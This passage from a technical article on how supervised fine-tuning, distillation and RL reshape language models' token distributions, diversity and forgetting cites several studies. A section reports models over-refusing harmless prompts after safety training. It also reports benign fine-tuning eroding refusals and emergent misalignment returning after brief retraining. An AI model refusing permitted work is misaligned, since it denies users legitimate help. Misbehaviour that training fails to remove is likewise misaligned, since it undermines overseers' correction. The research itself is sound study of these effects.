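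The figure of one half probably doesn't carry over to SFT, because distillation has two sources of conflict that SFT lacks. Advantages can be positive or negative, so two positions with nearly identical gradients can push in opposite directions, whereas in SFT they would reinforce each other. A large advantage can also magnify the gradient at a single position. In SFT the logit gradient is never more than 1.41 long, however unlikely the target, while an advantage of −22.5 makes the same vector 22.5 times as long. Zhang and colleagues measured only distillation, so how often SFT targets move the wrong way is still unmeasured.

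### Refusing harmless questions

Developers often use SFT to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", although the training data contained no refusals of such questions.

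In the smallest model, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form also rose, to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. One prompt is weak evidence about ordinary questions in general, but the rise suggests that refusals can spread to prompts with no obvious resemblance to the harmful ones, even with 20 helpful training examples for every refusal.

Lu and colleagues approximated the size of the kernel at the first token of the answer, which usually determines whether the model refuses or helps. The similarity between harmful and harmful-looking prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout SFT. This is more direct evidence for the stability assumption than Ren and Sutherland's bound, though it covers only 25 prompts of each kind.

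They also reduced the similarity before the safety training, by training an intermediate layer to give harmful and harmless prompts different internal vectors. The models then refused fewer harmless prompts while keeping most of their ability to refuse harmful ones. This makes it more likely that the similarity causes the spillover.

### Losing a behaviour that the data never mention

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the three-factor formula to the probability $S$ that a model's answer has some desired property, such as refusing a harmful request. At a single position, a change in the logits changes it by

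$$\Delta S \approx S(1 - S) \sum_v \left(q^+_v - q^-_v\right) \Delta z_v$$

where $q^+$ is the distribution of the next token among answers that end up with the property, and $q^-$ is the distribution among those that don't. Refusals therefore become more likely if the update raises the tokens typical of refusals more than those typical of compliance.

The SFT logit gradient is the model's probabilities minus the target distribution, so its effect on $S$ splits into two parts. Huang and colleagues call the effect of the target distribution the *driving force* and the effect of the model's own probabilities the *rebound force*. In the simplest case, the trained and observed contexts have the same probabilities, the similarity is the identity matrix, and refusals and other answers start with different tokens. The rebound force is then

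$$-S \sum_v (q^+_v)^2 + (1 - S)\sum_v (q^-_v)^2$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and its other answers all start with the same token. If the refusals all share a different first token, both sums are 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If the refusals are spread evenly over nine different first tokens, the first sum is only 0.11 and the rebound force is zero. As with the levelling described earlier, the gradient pushes hardest on whatever the model favours most. A behaviour that depends on one fixed phrase should therefore be easier to lose.

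Huang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful prompts, using four sets of refusals that ranged from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the models less safe. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster.

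The Alpaca result is good evidence that SFT can remove a behaviour its examples don't mention, but weaker evidence that the rebound force causes this. Alpaca's answers nearly always comply with the request, and compliance could spread to harmful prompts through the similarity, as refusals spread to harmless ones. The models had also trained on Alpaca before learning to refuse, so they were returning to familiar data. Huang and colleagues didn't measure either force directly, and they describe the experiments as testing consistency with the theory.

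Returning to familiar data can quickly restore a behaviour that later training appeared to remove. The same researchers trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores were close to their starting values, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back, even though the scores before retraining were about the same. This happened with safety, with positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, and with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Benign fine-tuning quickly suppressed the misbehaviour, but a few steps on the bad examples brought it back.

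## What the updates add up to over a whole dataset

The target token in one example is often a non-target in another, so examples that share a context can lower the probability of each other's targets. Whether a token gains probability over the whole dataset depends on how often it follows that context, compared with the probability the model already gives it.

### Contexts that repeat

Suppose a context occurs $n$ times in the dataset, and token $v$ follows it $n_v$ times. At each occurrence, the entry for $v$ in the logit gradient is $p_v$, minus 1 if $v$ is the target. For a fixed set of weights, the average over all the occurrences is

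$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y_i]\right) = p_v - \frac{n_v}{n} = p_v - q_v$$

where $q_v$ is the frequency with which $v$ follows the context. This is the gradient for a target distribution $q$, so many one-hot targets act on average like a single target made of their frequencies.

Suppose the vocabulary is the usual five tokens, and that A follows the context 60% of the time in the data and C follows it the other 40%.

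| Token | Initial probability | Frequency in the data | Average gradient at the start | Gradient at the end, target A | Gradient at the end, target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |

A is the most common continuation, but the average update lowers its logit because the model overestimates A's probability. Training settles where the probabilities equal the frequencies. At that point, 60% of the updates raise A's logit by 0.40 and 40% lower it by 0.60, so they cancel on average. The individual updates are still large, so with small batches the probabilities keep fluctuating around 0.60 and 0.40 until the learning rate falls.

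B, D and E never follow this context, so every occurrence pushes them down, but less and less as their probabilities shrink. If the logits can move freely, 100 average steps of size 0.1 bring A to about 0.57 and C to about 0.35, leaving about 0.08 for the other three tokens combined.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) groups a whole training set by context in this way. The average loss is then the entropy of the data's frequencies plus the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from those frequencies. In the example, the entropy is 0.67 and the divergence, the only part training can remove, starts at 0.46.

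When contexts repeat, SFT doesn't necessarily sharpen the model's distribution, although Fu and colleagues write that it "systematically sharpens" it. A model that started with a probability of 0.98 for A would become less certain after training on these examples.

### Contexts that occur once

Thrampoulidis treats repeated contexts as the normal case, which is reasonable for short contexts in a very large pretraining corpus. In SFT data, however, a long prefix usually occurs only once, because few datasets contain several answers to the same prompt, and when they do, the answers soon diverge.

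When a prefix occurs only once in the dataset, $q$ is one-hot. Suppose good writers would continue a prefix with A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, but the only example happens to contain C. The loss at that position keeps falling as the probability of C rises past 0.40, and it is lowest when that probability is 1.

C does approach 1 more and more slowly. With just two tokens and free logits, the gap $s$ between the target's logit and the other one grows at the rate $2(1 - p_y)$. Once the gap is large, $1 - p_y$ is approximately $e^{-s}$, so

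$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{s} = e^{s} \cdot 2(1 - p_y) \approx 2, \qquad 1 - p_y \approx \frac{1}{2t}$$

Halving the remaining probability therefore takes about twice as much training. In practice, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate determine how far that probability falls.

### What the output matrix can match

If the network treated every context separately, training on unique contexts would teach it nothing about frequencies. But the output matrix receives only a hidden state, and similar contexts have similar hidden states. At position $i$, the gradient for token $v$'s row is $(p_{i,v} - \mathbf{1}[v = y_i])\,h_i$. Adding up the positions and stacking the rows gives the gradient for the whole matrix, which must be zero at an optimum:

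$$\sum_i \left(p_i - e_{y_i}\right) h_i^\top = 0$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of probabilities at position $i$, and $e_{y_i}$ is the one-hot target. For a single token $v$, the condition becomes

$$\sum_i p_{i,v}\, h_i = \sum_{i:\, y_i = v} h_i$$

The left side adds up all the hidden states, weighted by the probability the model gives $v$. The right side adds up only the hidden states at positions where $v$ is the target. If one entry of the hidden state is 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere, the total probability of "le" over all the French positions must equal the number of times "le" occurs there. The condition doesn't determine the probability of "le" in any particular French sentence.

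The output matrix can match token frequencies only along directions that the hidden states can express. For example, take three contexts with hidden states (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), followed by A, C and A. If A and C are the only tokens, the best output matrix gives A a probability of 2/3 in all three contexts. These probabilities add up to 2, which matches A's count. If each context is weighted by its second coordinate, the predicted and actual totals for A are both zero. But C has a probability of only 1/3 in the one context it follows. The difference between the two logits changes linearly with the second coordinate, so the output matrix can't make C more likely in the middle context without also making it more likely in at least one of the others.

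A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions gives 4,096 such conditions per token, while an SFT dataset can have many millions of positions. But training also changes the hidden states. If the network moves the middle context's hidden state in a third direction, the output matrix can separate it from the other two, and C's probability there can approach 1. Training can therefore begin by matching frequencies across groups of similar contexts and later fit the individual token in each example.

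Thrampoulidis works out when an output matrix with fixed hidden states can approach the lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of the data. The matrix must be able to reproduce the frequency ratios among the tokens that follow each context, and to give all those tokens higher logits than the ones that never follow it. The loss approaches the entropy only as the weights grow without bound, because a softmax never gives a token zero probability. When every context has a single continuation, there are no ratios to reproduce, and the weights only need to keep growing in a way that raises that token's logit further above the others.

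Matching frequencies is closely related to *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces calibration because training should make any correction to the model's confidence that reduces the loss and is easy for the network to learn. If only 60% of those answers were right, lowering the confidence would reduce the loss. The condition on the output matrix is a simple case, because at the optimum no change that is linear in the hidden state would reduce the loss.

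In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Chat models weren't, but their training included more than SFT. The argument also depends on the loss on new text. Pretraining mostly uses each text about once, so its training loss is close to the loss on new text. With several passes over a small SFT dataset, the two losses can move further apart, because the model can lower its training loss by learning the particular answers.

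### Why entropy can rise before it falls

Fu and colleagues recorded entropy while fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-Math-7B. When they started from the base model, entropy rose briefly and then fell steadily. When they applied SFT after reinforcement learning, entropy started near zero, jumped, declined gradually and levelled off after about 90 steps.

The gradient can account for both rises. The example answers came from other models, so they contain tokens that have low probability under the model being trained. As shown earlier, training on such a token usually spreads the distribution out before narrowing it.

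Entropy has to rise more during SFT if the model has already been through reinforcement learning. Suppose the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and SFT makes another token the most likely. At some point the two must be equally likely, so neither can have more than half the probability, and the entropy at that position is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. A base model that already spreads its probability over several tokens starts with higher entropy, so the rise is smaller. The recorded entropy is an average over positions, so the size of the rise also depends on how many positions get a new most likely token.

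Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 49.4% after reinforcement learning to 37.4% after the additional SFT, whereas SFT on the base model raised it from 34.0% to 47.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute the plateau to a loss of *plasticity*, the ability to learn from further training. The formula $p - q$ doesn't explain the plateau, because a limit set by the entropy of the examples should also have stopped the decline in the base model, assuming both runs used the same data.

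### Confidence in wrong answers

Fine-tuning can make a model more confident on new questions without making it right more often. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with final answers but no reasoning. They measured *pass@N*, the share of test problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled answers is correct.

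| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

After each training pass, a single sample was more likely to be right, but a set of 256 samples was less likely to include a right answer. This can happen only when pass@N is averaged over several problems, because on a single problem it is $1 - (1 - p)^N$, which always rises with the probability $p$ of a correct answer. A model that is certain and right on one problem, and certain and wrong on another, scores 50% however many samples it draws. A model that gives the correct answer to each problem a probability of 0.1 scores 10% with one sample but 81% with 16.

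Chen and colleagues found that throughout training, the model gave increasing probability to its greedy answer, the one it produces by always choosing the most likely token. They also found that only a small share of its highly confident answers were right. Each training problem has one target answer, so the loss rewards ever greater confidence in it. The model evidently carries some of that confidence over to new problems, whose answers it hasn't learned.

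Repetition isn't the only cause. Near the end of the first pass, Chen and colleagues computed how a gradient step on training problems the model hadn't yet seen would change pass@256, and found that steps on the easiest ones would lower it. Training also harmed pass@k much less when the examples included reasoning. With those examples, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, and was 60.9% after five, a drop within the margin of error.

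### Variety among samples

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from Gemma-2-2B at different stages of SFT. With longer training, the solutions contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and they became more similar in meaning.

Open-ended writing also becomes less varied. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca. They scored how much wording the answers to the same prompt shared, from 0 to 100. For Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short instructions. The overlap rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except short stories by Qwen-3-8B,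 which had already been post-trained and kept trying to reason step by step. An automatic judge rated the answers better after SFT in all 12, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the drop in variety to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining and neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Their main evidence is that loss functions designed to counter each problem kept more variety. But if a token follows a repeated context 2% of the time, the average gradient raises its probability whenever it is below 0.02, so the optimum doesn't neglect it. The neglect must come from stopping training early, from contexts that occur only once, or from hidden states that don't distinguish the rare cases.

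The data matter as well as the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared released versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. After SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, this variety was 62% below the base model's. The developers then fine-tuned that version on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which brought some of the variety back, to 38% below the base model's. This fits the idea that training moves a model towards the spread of its data, but the second dataset also left out the reasoning and added new kinds of task, so the number of sources may not be the only reason.

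To check how much of the decline in variety came from losing wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. After the full post-training, which included more than SFT, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions and 57 to 64% on maths problems, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Unlike Klypa and Cherednichenko, they found that wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied, even as meanings became more alike. The two papers used different models, training and measures of wording.

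### When repetition helps

The strongest evidence that repetition is not necessarily harmful comes from fine-tuning on long reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave every model 51,200 updates, each on one example, and varied how many different examples those updates covered. The table gives average results on two competition maths tests and a set of graduate-level science questions. "Solved at least once" means solved in at least one of 16 attempts for maths and one of 4 for science.

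| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B, average accuracy | Olmo3-7B, solved at least once | Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | Qwen3-4B, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 63.8% | 29.1% | 50.3% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 12.4% | 37.6% |

After 32 passes over the training data, the target was the most likely token at essentially every training position. On held-out examples, Olmo3-7B's loss had risen and its entropy had fallen, the usual signs of overfitting. Yet it solved far more problems, including when it had several attempts. Further passes did not improve Olmo3-7B and clearly hurt Qwen3-4B.

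Part of the explanation is that models have to finish an answer to get it right. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Lower entropy probably also makes long answers less error-prone by shrinking the tail of unlikely tokens that could ruin them. Over thousands of tokens, that benefit could outweigh the loss of alternatives. Chen and colleagues' direct answers are only a few tokens long, so they would benefit much less. Kopiczko and colleagues describe the cause of repetition's advantage as an open problem.

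Wu and colleagues found that models pretrained to have lower entropy performed better after reinforcement learning.

### Moving the examples closer to the model

A developer can change $q$ instead of the loss. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite the example answers so that the model being trained gives them higher probability, and then use ordinary SFT. Their ideal data come from the model's own distribution, restricted to acceptable answers. Of all distributions that contain only acceptable answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model. That divergence is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that the model writes an acceptable answer unaided. If $Z$ is 1%, the divergence is 4.6.

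Waiting for the model to write acceptable answers by itself would take too long on hard problems, so the method starts from an expert's solution. The model reads that solution and writes its own version in blocks. The program repeatedly cuts the draft at a random point and has the model write a new continuation, with the expert's solution still in view. It keeps the new draft if the model would give it a higher probability than the old one without the expert's solution in view. About 94 to 96% of the finished answers were correct.

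The table compares the original models with the same models after SFT on the experts' answers and after SFT on the rewritten answers. Scores for prior abilities are averages over benchmarks outside the area being trained.

| Task and model | Task accuracy: original | Expert answers | Rewritten answers | Prior abilities: original | Expert answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
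| Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.3% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 59.7% | 52.0% | 58.6% |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 32.8% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.1% | 59.0% | 61.7% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.5% | 24.3% | 49.5% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 59.7% | 35.3% | 51.6% |

In maths, SFT on the experts' solutions made the model worse at the task it was being trained for. In medicine, a single rewrite without the repeated sampling did about as well as the full method, scoring 45.7% on the task and 51.2% on prior abilities. In chemistry, the single rewrite didn't help Qwen on the task, where it scored 61.3%. The answers also have to suit the model. Qwen scored only 57.3% when trained on chemistry answers rewritten for Olmo, less than with the experts' originals.

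The formula $p - q$ suggests why this works. If the examples were ordinary samples from the model, the average push on every logit would be zero at the start of training. Rewritten answers keep what makes them correct but remove much of the expert's phrasing, so less of the update goes into changing the model's style. But each context still has a one-hot target, so many passes over one rewritten answer would push its tokens' probabilities towards 1. Karan and colleagues used one or two passes for chemistry and maths, and up to six for medicine.

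Karan and colleagues also tested whether this training only makes the model more consistent at what it could already do. If so, the original model should catch up when both get many attempts. On the chemistry questions, Olmo trained on rewritten answers stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried. The original model never solved some questions that the trained model solved in as many as 67% of its attempts. So SFT can extend the range of problems a model solves, at least with answers adapted to that model. They didn't plot this comparison for SFT on the experts' answers. A model can also solve more problems while producing less varied solutions to each one.

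## How broad the changes are, and whether the gradient or the data is responsible

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards can raise a model's accuracy about as much as SFT while changing far fewer of its next-token distributions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method and compared the probabilities of the tokens in its answers before and after training. SFT shifted these probabilities throughout the answers. RL left most of them almost unchanged, including those for numbers and the statements in proofs, and shifted only a small subset.

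They also measured how far each model's token probabilities were from those of three reference models, including the base model. SFT moved the model further from the base than RL did. When they ran RL after SFT, the model became more accurate while moving back towards the base, so some of the shift caused by SFT wasn't needed for accuracy.

The paper describes the scored text as "responses generated by fine-tuned and base models", which doesn't make clear whether both methods were compared on the same text. The comparison also measures only the tokens in the answers, so it can't show how probabilities changed across the rest of the vocabulary.

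### Comparing whole distributions

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared distributions instead of single tokens, using *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This measure averages two distributions $P$ and $Q$ into a third, $M$, and then averages the KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from it:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

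Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In the five-token example, when training towards C has raised C's probability from 0.10 to 0.26, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the starting distribution is 0.025. When C's probability reaches 0.943, it is 0.43.

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, on 32 answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. With SimpleRL, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions. With DAPO, a less constrained method with no penalty for moving away from the base model, it was near zero at more than 83%.

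For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model for five passes on 42,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Their plots show that SFT produced high divergence at a much larger share of positions than RLVR did, with larger values at those positions. The two RLVR versions changed most at the start of an answer and a little at the end. The SFT model also changed most near the start, but its divergence was raised throughout the answer.

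SFT also more often moved a token that was very unlikely under the base model to the top rank. With DAPO, the new top-ranked token had a base-model probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of positions with a divergence above 0.1. With SimpleRL, this almost never happened.

### Whose text, and how much of the vocabulary

The team scored each RLVR model on its own answers, and their discussion implies that they did the same for the SFT model. The SFT model had learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, so its answers contain contexts that the base model would seldom have produced. The comparison therefore mixes how much each method changes the predictions in a given context with how unfamiliar the trained model's contexts are to the base model. Scoring every model on one shared set of answers would separate these effects. A model's own answers are still the right text for describing how its behaviour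 changes in use.

The figures of 83% and 98% also come from truncated distributions, so they don't show that probabilities in the rest of the vocabulary stayed the same. At each position, the team kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7, because that is how they sampled the answers. If training lowers the leading token from 0.95 to 0.75, both truncated distributions contain only that token, and the divergence is zero. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and found the same sparse pattern.

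The small changes seem to matter little for accuracy. The team had the base model write answers, but used the RLVR model's choice of token wherever the divergence was above a threshold between 0.03 and 0.1. Replacing a small fraction of the tokens was enough to recover the RLVR model's gains. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the RLVR model's tokens with the base model's choices removed those gains.

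In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that SFT broadly changed how models represent text unrelated to the training task. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through RL or SFT, and measured whether each paragraph's internal vector still had the same neighbours as in the base model. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

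### The same gradient

Fu and colleagues explain the breadth of SFT by its gradient, which pushes up the target token and pushes down every other token in the vocabulary. But reinforcement learning does this too. As in on-policy distillation, its update is the SFT step towards the token $a$ that the model drew, multiplied by the advantage $\alpha$. If the logits can move freely, they change by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\alpha\left(\mathbf{1}[v = a] - p_v\right)$$

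Under both methods, the gradient moves the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so the form of the gradient can't explain why SFT changes more positions. The methods differ in which tokens they train on and how they weight them.

### Averages over the model's own text

If a developer draws SFT targets from the model itself, the average push on every logit is zero because each token $v$ is the target with probability $p_v$. The same holds for whole answers, because the gradients of the probabilities of all possible answers add up to zero.

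This cancellation lasts only while the samples match the model's current probabilities. With many passes over one fixed dataset, the model will learn the particular answers in it. If the developer draws new samples from the current model at every step, the expected gradient stays at zero, and the probabilities change only at random.

In RL, the pushes have different weights. Let $\alpha_v$ be the average advantage of the answers in which the model draws $v$ at this position, and let $\bar\alpha = \sum_a p_a \alpha_a$ be the average over all tokens. The expected push on $v$ is

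$$\sum_a p_a\,\alpha_a\left(\mathbf{1}[v = a] - p_v\right) = p_v\left(\alpha_v - \bar\alpha\right)$$

A token's logit rises if answers containing it do better than average. Suppose the model draws token C 10% of the time, and answers correctly 90% of the time after C and 40% of the time after any other token. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is 0.45.

| Token | Probability | Chance of a correct answer | Expected RL push | SFT push, target C |
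|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.0350 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.0075 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.0450 | +0.90 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.0020 | −0.04 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.0005 | −0.01 |

Every entry in the RL column is one twentieth of the SFT entry. Whenever one token is better than the rest and the rest are equally good, the expected RL update points in the same direction as an SFT update towards that token. Its size is that of the SFT update multiplied by the token's probability (0.10 here) and by its advantage over the others (0.50).

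Now suppose the choice of token only affects how the model phrases a step, and the model is equally likely to succeed with any of five phrasings. Every entry in the RL column becomes zero, but the SFT column doesn't change, because the example still contains C. Much of any answer consists of choices like this, which could explain why SFT changes the probabilities throughout an answer while RL changes them at a few positions.

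*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) defines a position's *influence* as the average distance between each token's chance of success and the overall chance, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This equals the sum of the absolute values in the RL column, which is 0.09 in the example. The same sum for the SFT column is 1.80.

They prove that the square of the influence is at most twice the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the distribution it would have if it were certain to succeed. Nobody can compute the second distribution directly, so they approximate it by putting a correct solution in the prompt. In the reasoning they examined, the solution barely changed the predictions at most positions but changed them a lot at a few. If the approximation is good, the expected RL push is close to zero at nearly every position.

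These are averages, and a real RL run draws only a few answers per prompt. GRPO, a widely used RLVR method on which DAPO builds, compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt's group of answers and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A wrong answer therefore pushes down the probability of even its harmless phrases, and this effect cancels only when the same phrases also appear in right answers. Long contexts almost never repeat, so the cancellation depends on the model using the same weights for similar contexts.

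The gradient at each token also tends to be smaller when the model trains on its own text. Averaged over tokens sampled from the model, the squared length of the SFT logit gradient is $1 - \sum_u p_u^2$, or 0.48 in the five-token example, compared with 1.32 for target C. When the model gives one token a probability of 0.98, this average is about 0.04, but a training example with a different token in that position gives a squared length of nearly 2.

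### Pushing an unlikely token down

Negative advantages are the most visible difference between RL and SFT, and they also affect tokens the model did not draw. Suppose the model draws E, which has a probability of 0.01, and the advantage is −1. The update is the SFT step with its signs reversed, so it lowers E's logit and raises the other four, each in proportion to its probability. To first order, the changes in units of $\eta$ are as follows.

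| Token | Probability | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.186 | +0.130 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.364 | −0.055 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.414 | −0.041 |
| D | 0.04 | −0.474 | −0.019 |
| E | 0.01 | −1.504 | −0.015 |

E had very little probability to lose, yet A gains almost nine times as much as E loses. The rest of A's gain comes from B, C and D, whose probabilities fall because their logits rise by less than the logarithm of the softmax denominator does. This is the squeezing effect described earlier.

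Ren and Sutherland show that the penalised token always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens usually lose, and they lose more when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens and when the penalised token was already improbable. In the example, if the update penalised the more probable B instead of E, A would gain 0.228, of which 0.184 would come from B itself.

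How much this matters depends on how often training penalises improbable tokens. In direct preference optimization on a fixed dataset, the rejected answers were usually written by other models or people, so those answers can contain many tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland use this effect to explain why nearly every answer they tracked lost probability during such training. In RL, an update can penalise E only if the model has drawn it, and the model draws E once in a hundred draws.

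If answers with E always fail and all others succeed half the time, the expected changes shrink to 0.005 times those in the table. B, C and D still lose probability, even though answers containing them succeed slightly more often than average.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing limits what RL can discover. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave it 128 attempts at each 2025 AIME problem. The share of problems solved at least once didn't rise steadily with more training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 training questions. Other causes of concentration could produce the same result, so this is only indirect evidence for squeezing.

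As a remedy, they alternated RL with a phase that is in effect SFT on the model's own text. This phase raises the probability of answers the model generated during RL, favouring the unlikely ones. On BRUMO, another maths competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3% of the problems within 128 attempts, ten percentage points more than with GRPO alone. The result fits the earlier finding that small SFT steps towards unlikely tokens spread a distribution out.

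### Keeping the gradient and changing the data

If the data is responsible, SFT should change the model less when its examples are closer to what the model would write. *RL's Razor* tests this in several ways. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL and with SFT on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using many combinations of settings, and measured how much its scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. With RL, the model learned the new task and lost almost nothing. With SFT on answers written by stronger models, it reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities.

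The experiment on the chemistry questions compares four methods. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, both right and wrong. A simpler method, 1–0 Reinforce, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Ordinary SFT uses correct answers from another model, and SimPO adds wrong answers from another model as negative examples.

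Both methods that used the model's own answers learned the task with a smaller KL divergence from the base model and less forgetting than SFT and SimPO. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters and the negative examples don't, contrary to the view that negative examples are why RL forgets less.

The comparison between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is a weaker test of whether negative updates matter than it looks. The two methods differ mainly in the baseline that GRPO subtracts from the reward, and a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when the model writes the answers. So they should behave similarly even if negative updates have strong effects. The comparison between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT is much more informative, because both apply the same positive push to every token in a correct answer and differ only in where the answer comes from.

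A small image-recognition experiment shows how the training data affects forgetting. A network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 could correctly be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One SFT run used 0 for all the even digits and 1 for all the odd ones. Another used the correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original distribution. The network trained on those labels forgot less than one trained with RL.

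The same reasoning applies to tokens. If A, B and C are all acceptable in the five-token example and D and E are wrong, restricting the model's distribution to the acceptable tokens gives probabilities of about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.11. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is only 0.05. An SFT example that contains C instead sets a target with all the probability on C, which has a divergence of 2.30 but is no more correct than the restricted distribution.

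Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct distribution. The proof assumes that the set of distributions the model can represent has a convenient shape, which isn't true of real networks. Their direct experiments are therefore more persuasive, especially one that used an RL-trained model's answers as an ordinary SFT dataset. The resulting model had the same balance of learning and forgetting as the RL-trained model. Because that dataset was fixed, the model being trained doesn't have to write its own examples, as long as they are close to what it would write.

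Across the image-recognition runs, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%. For language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is strong, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why diverging further from the base model on a new task damages performance on old ones.

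### When the teacher is the same model

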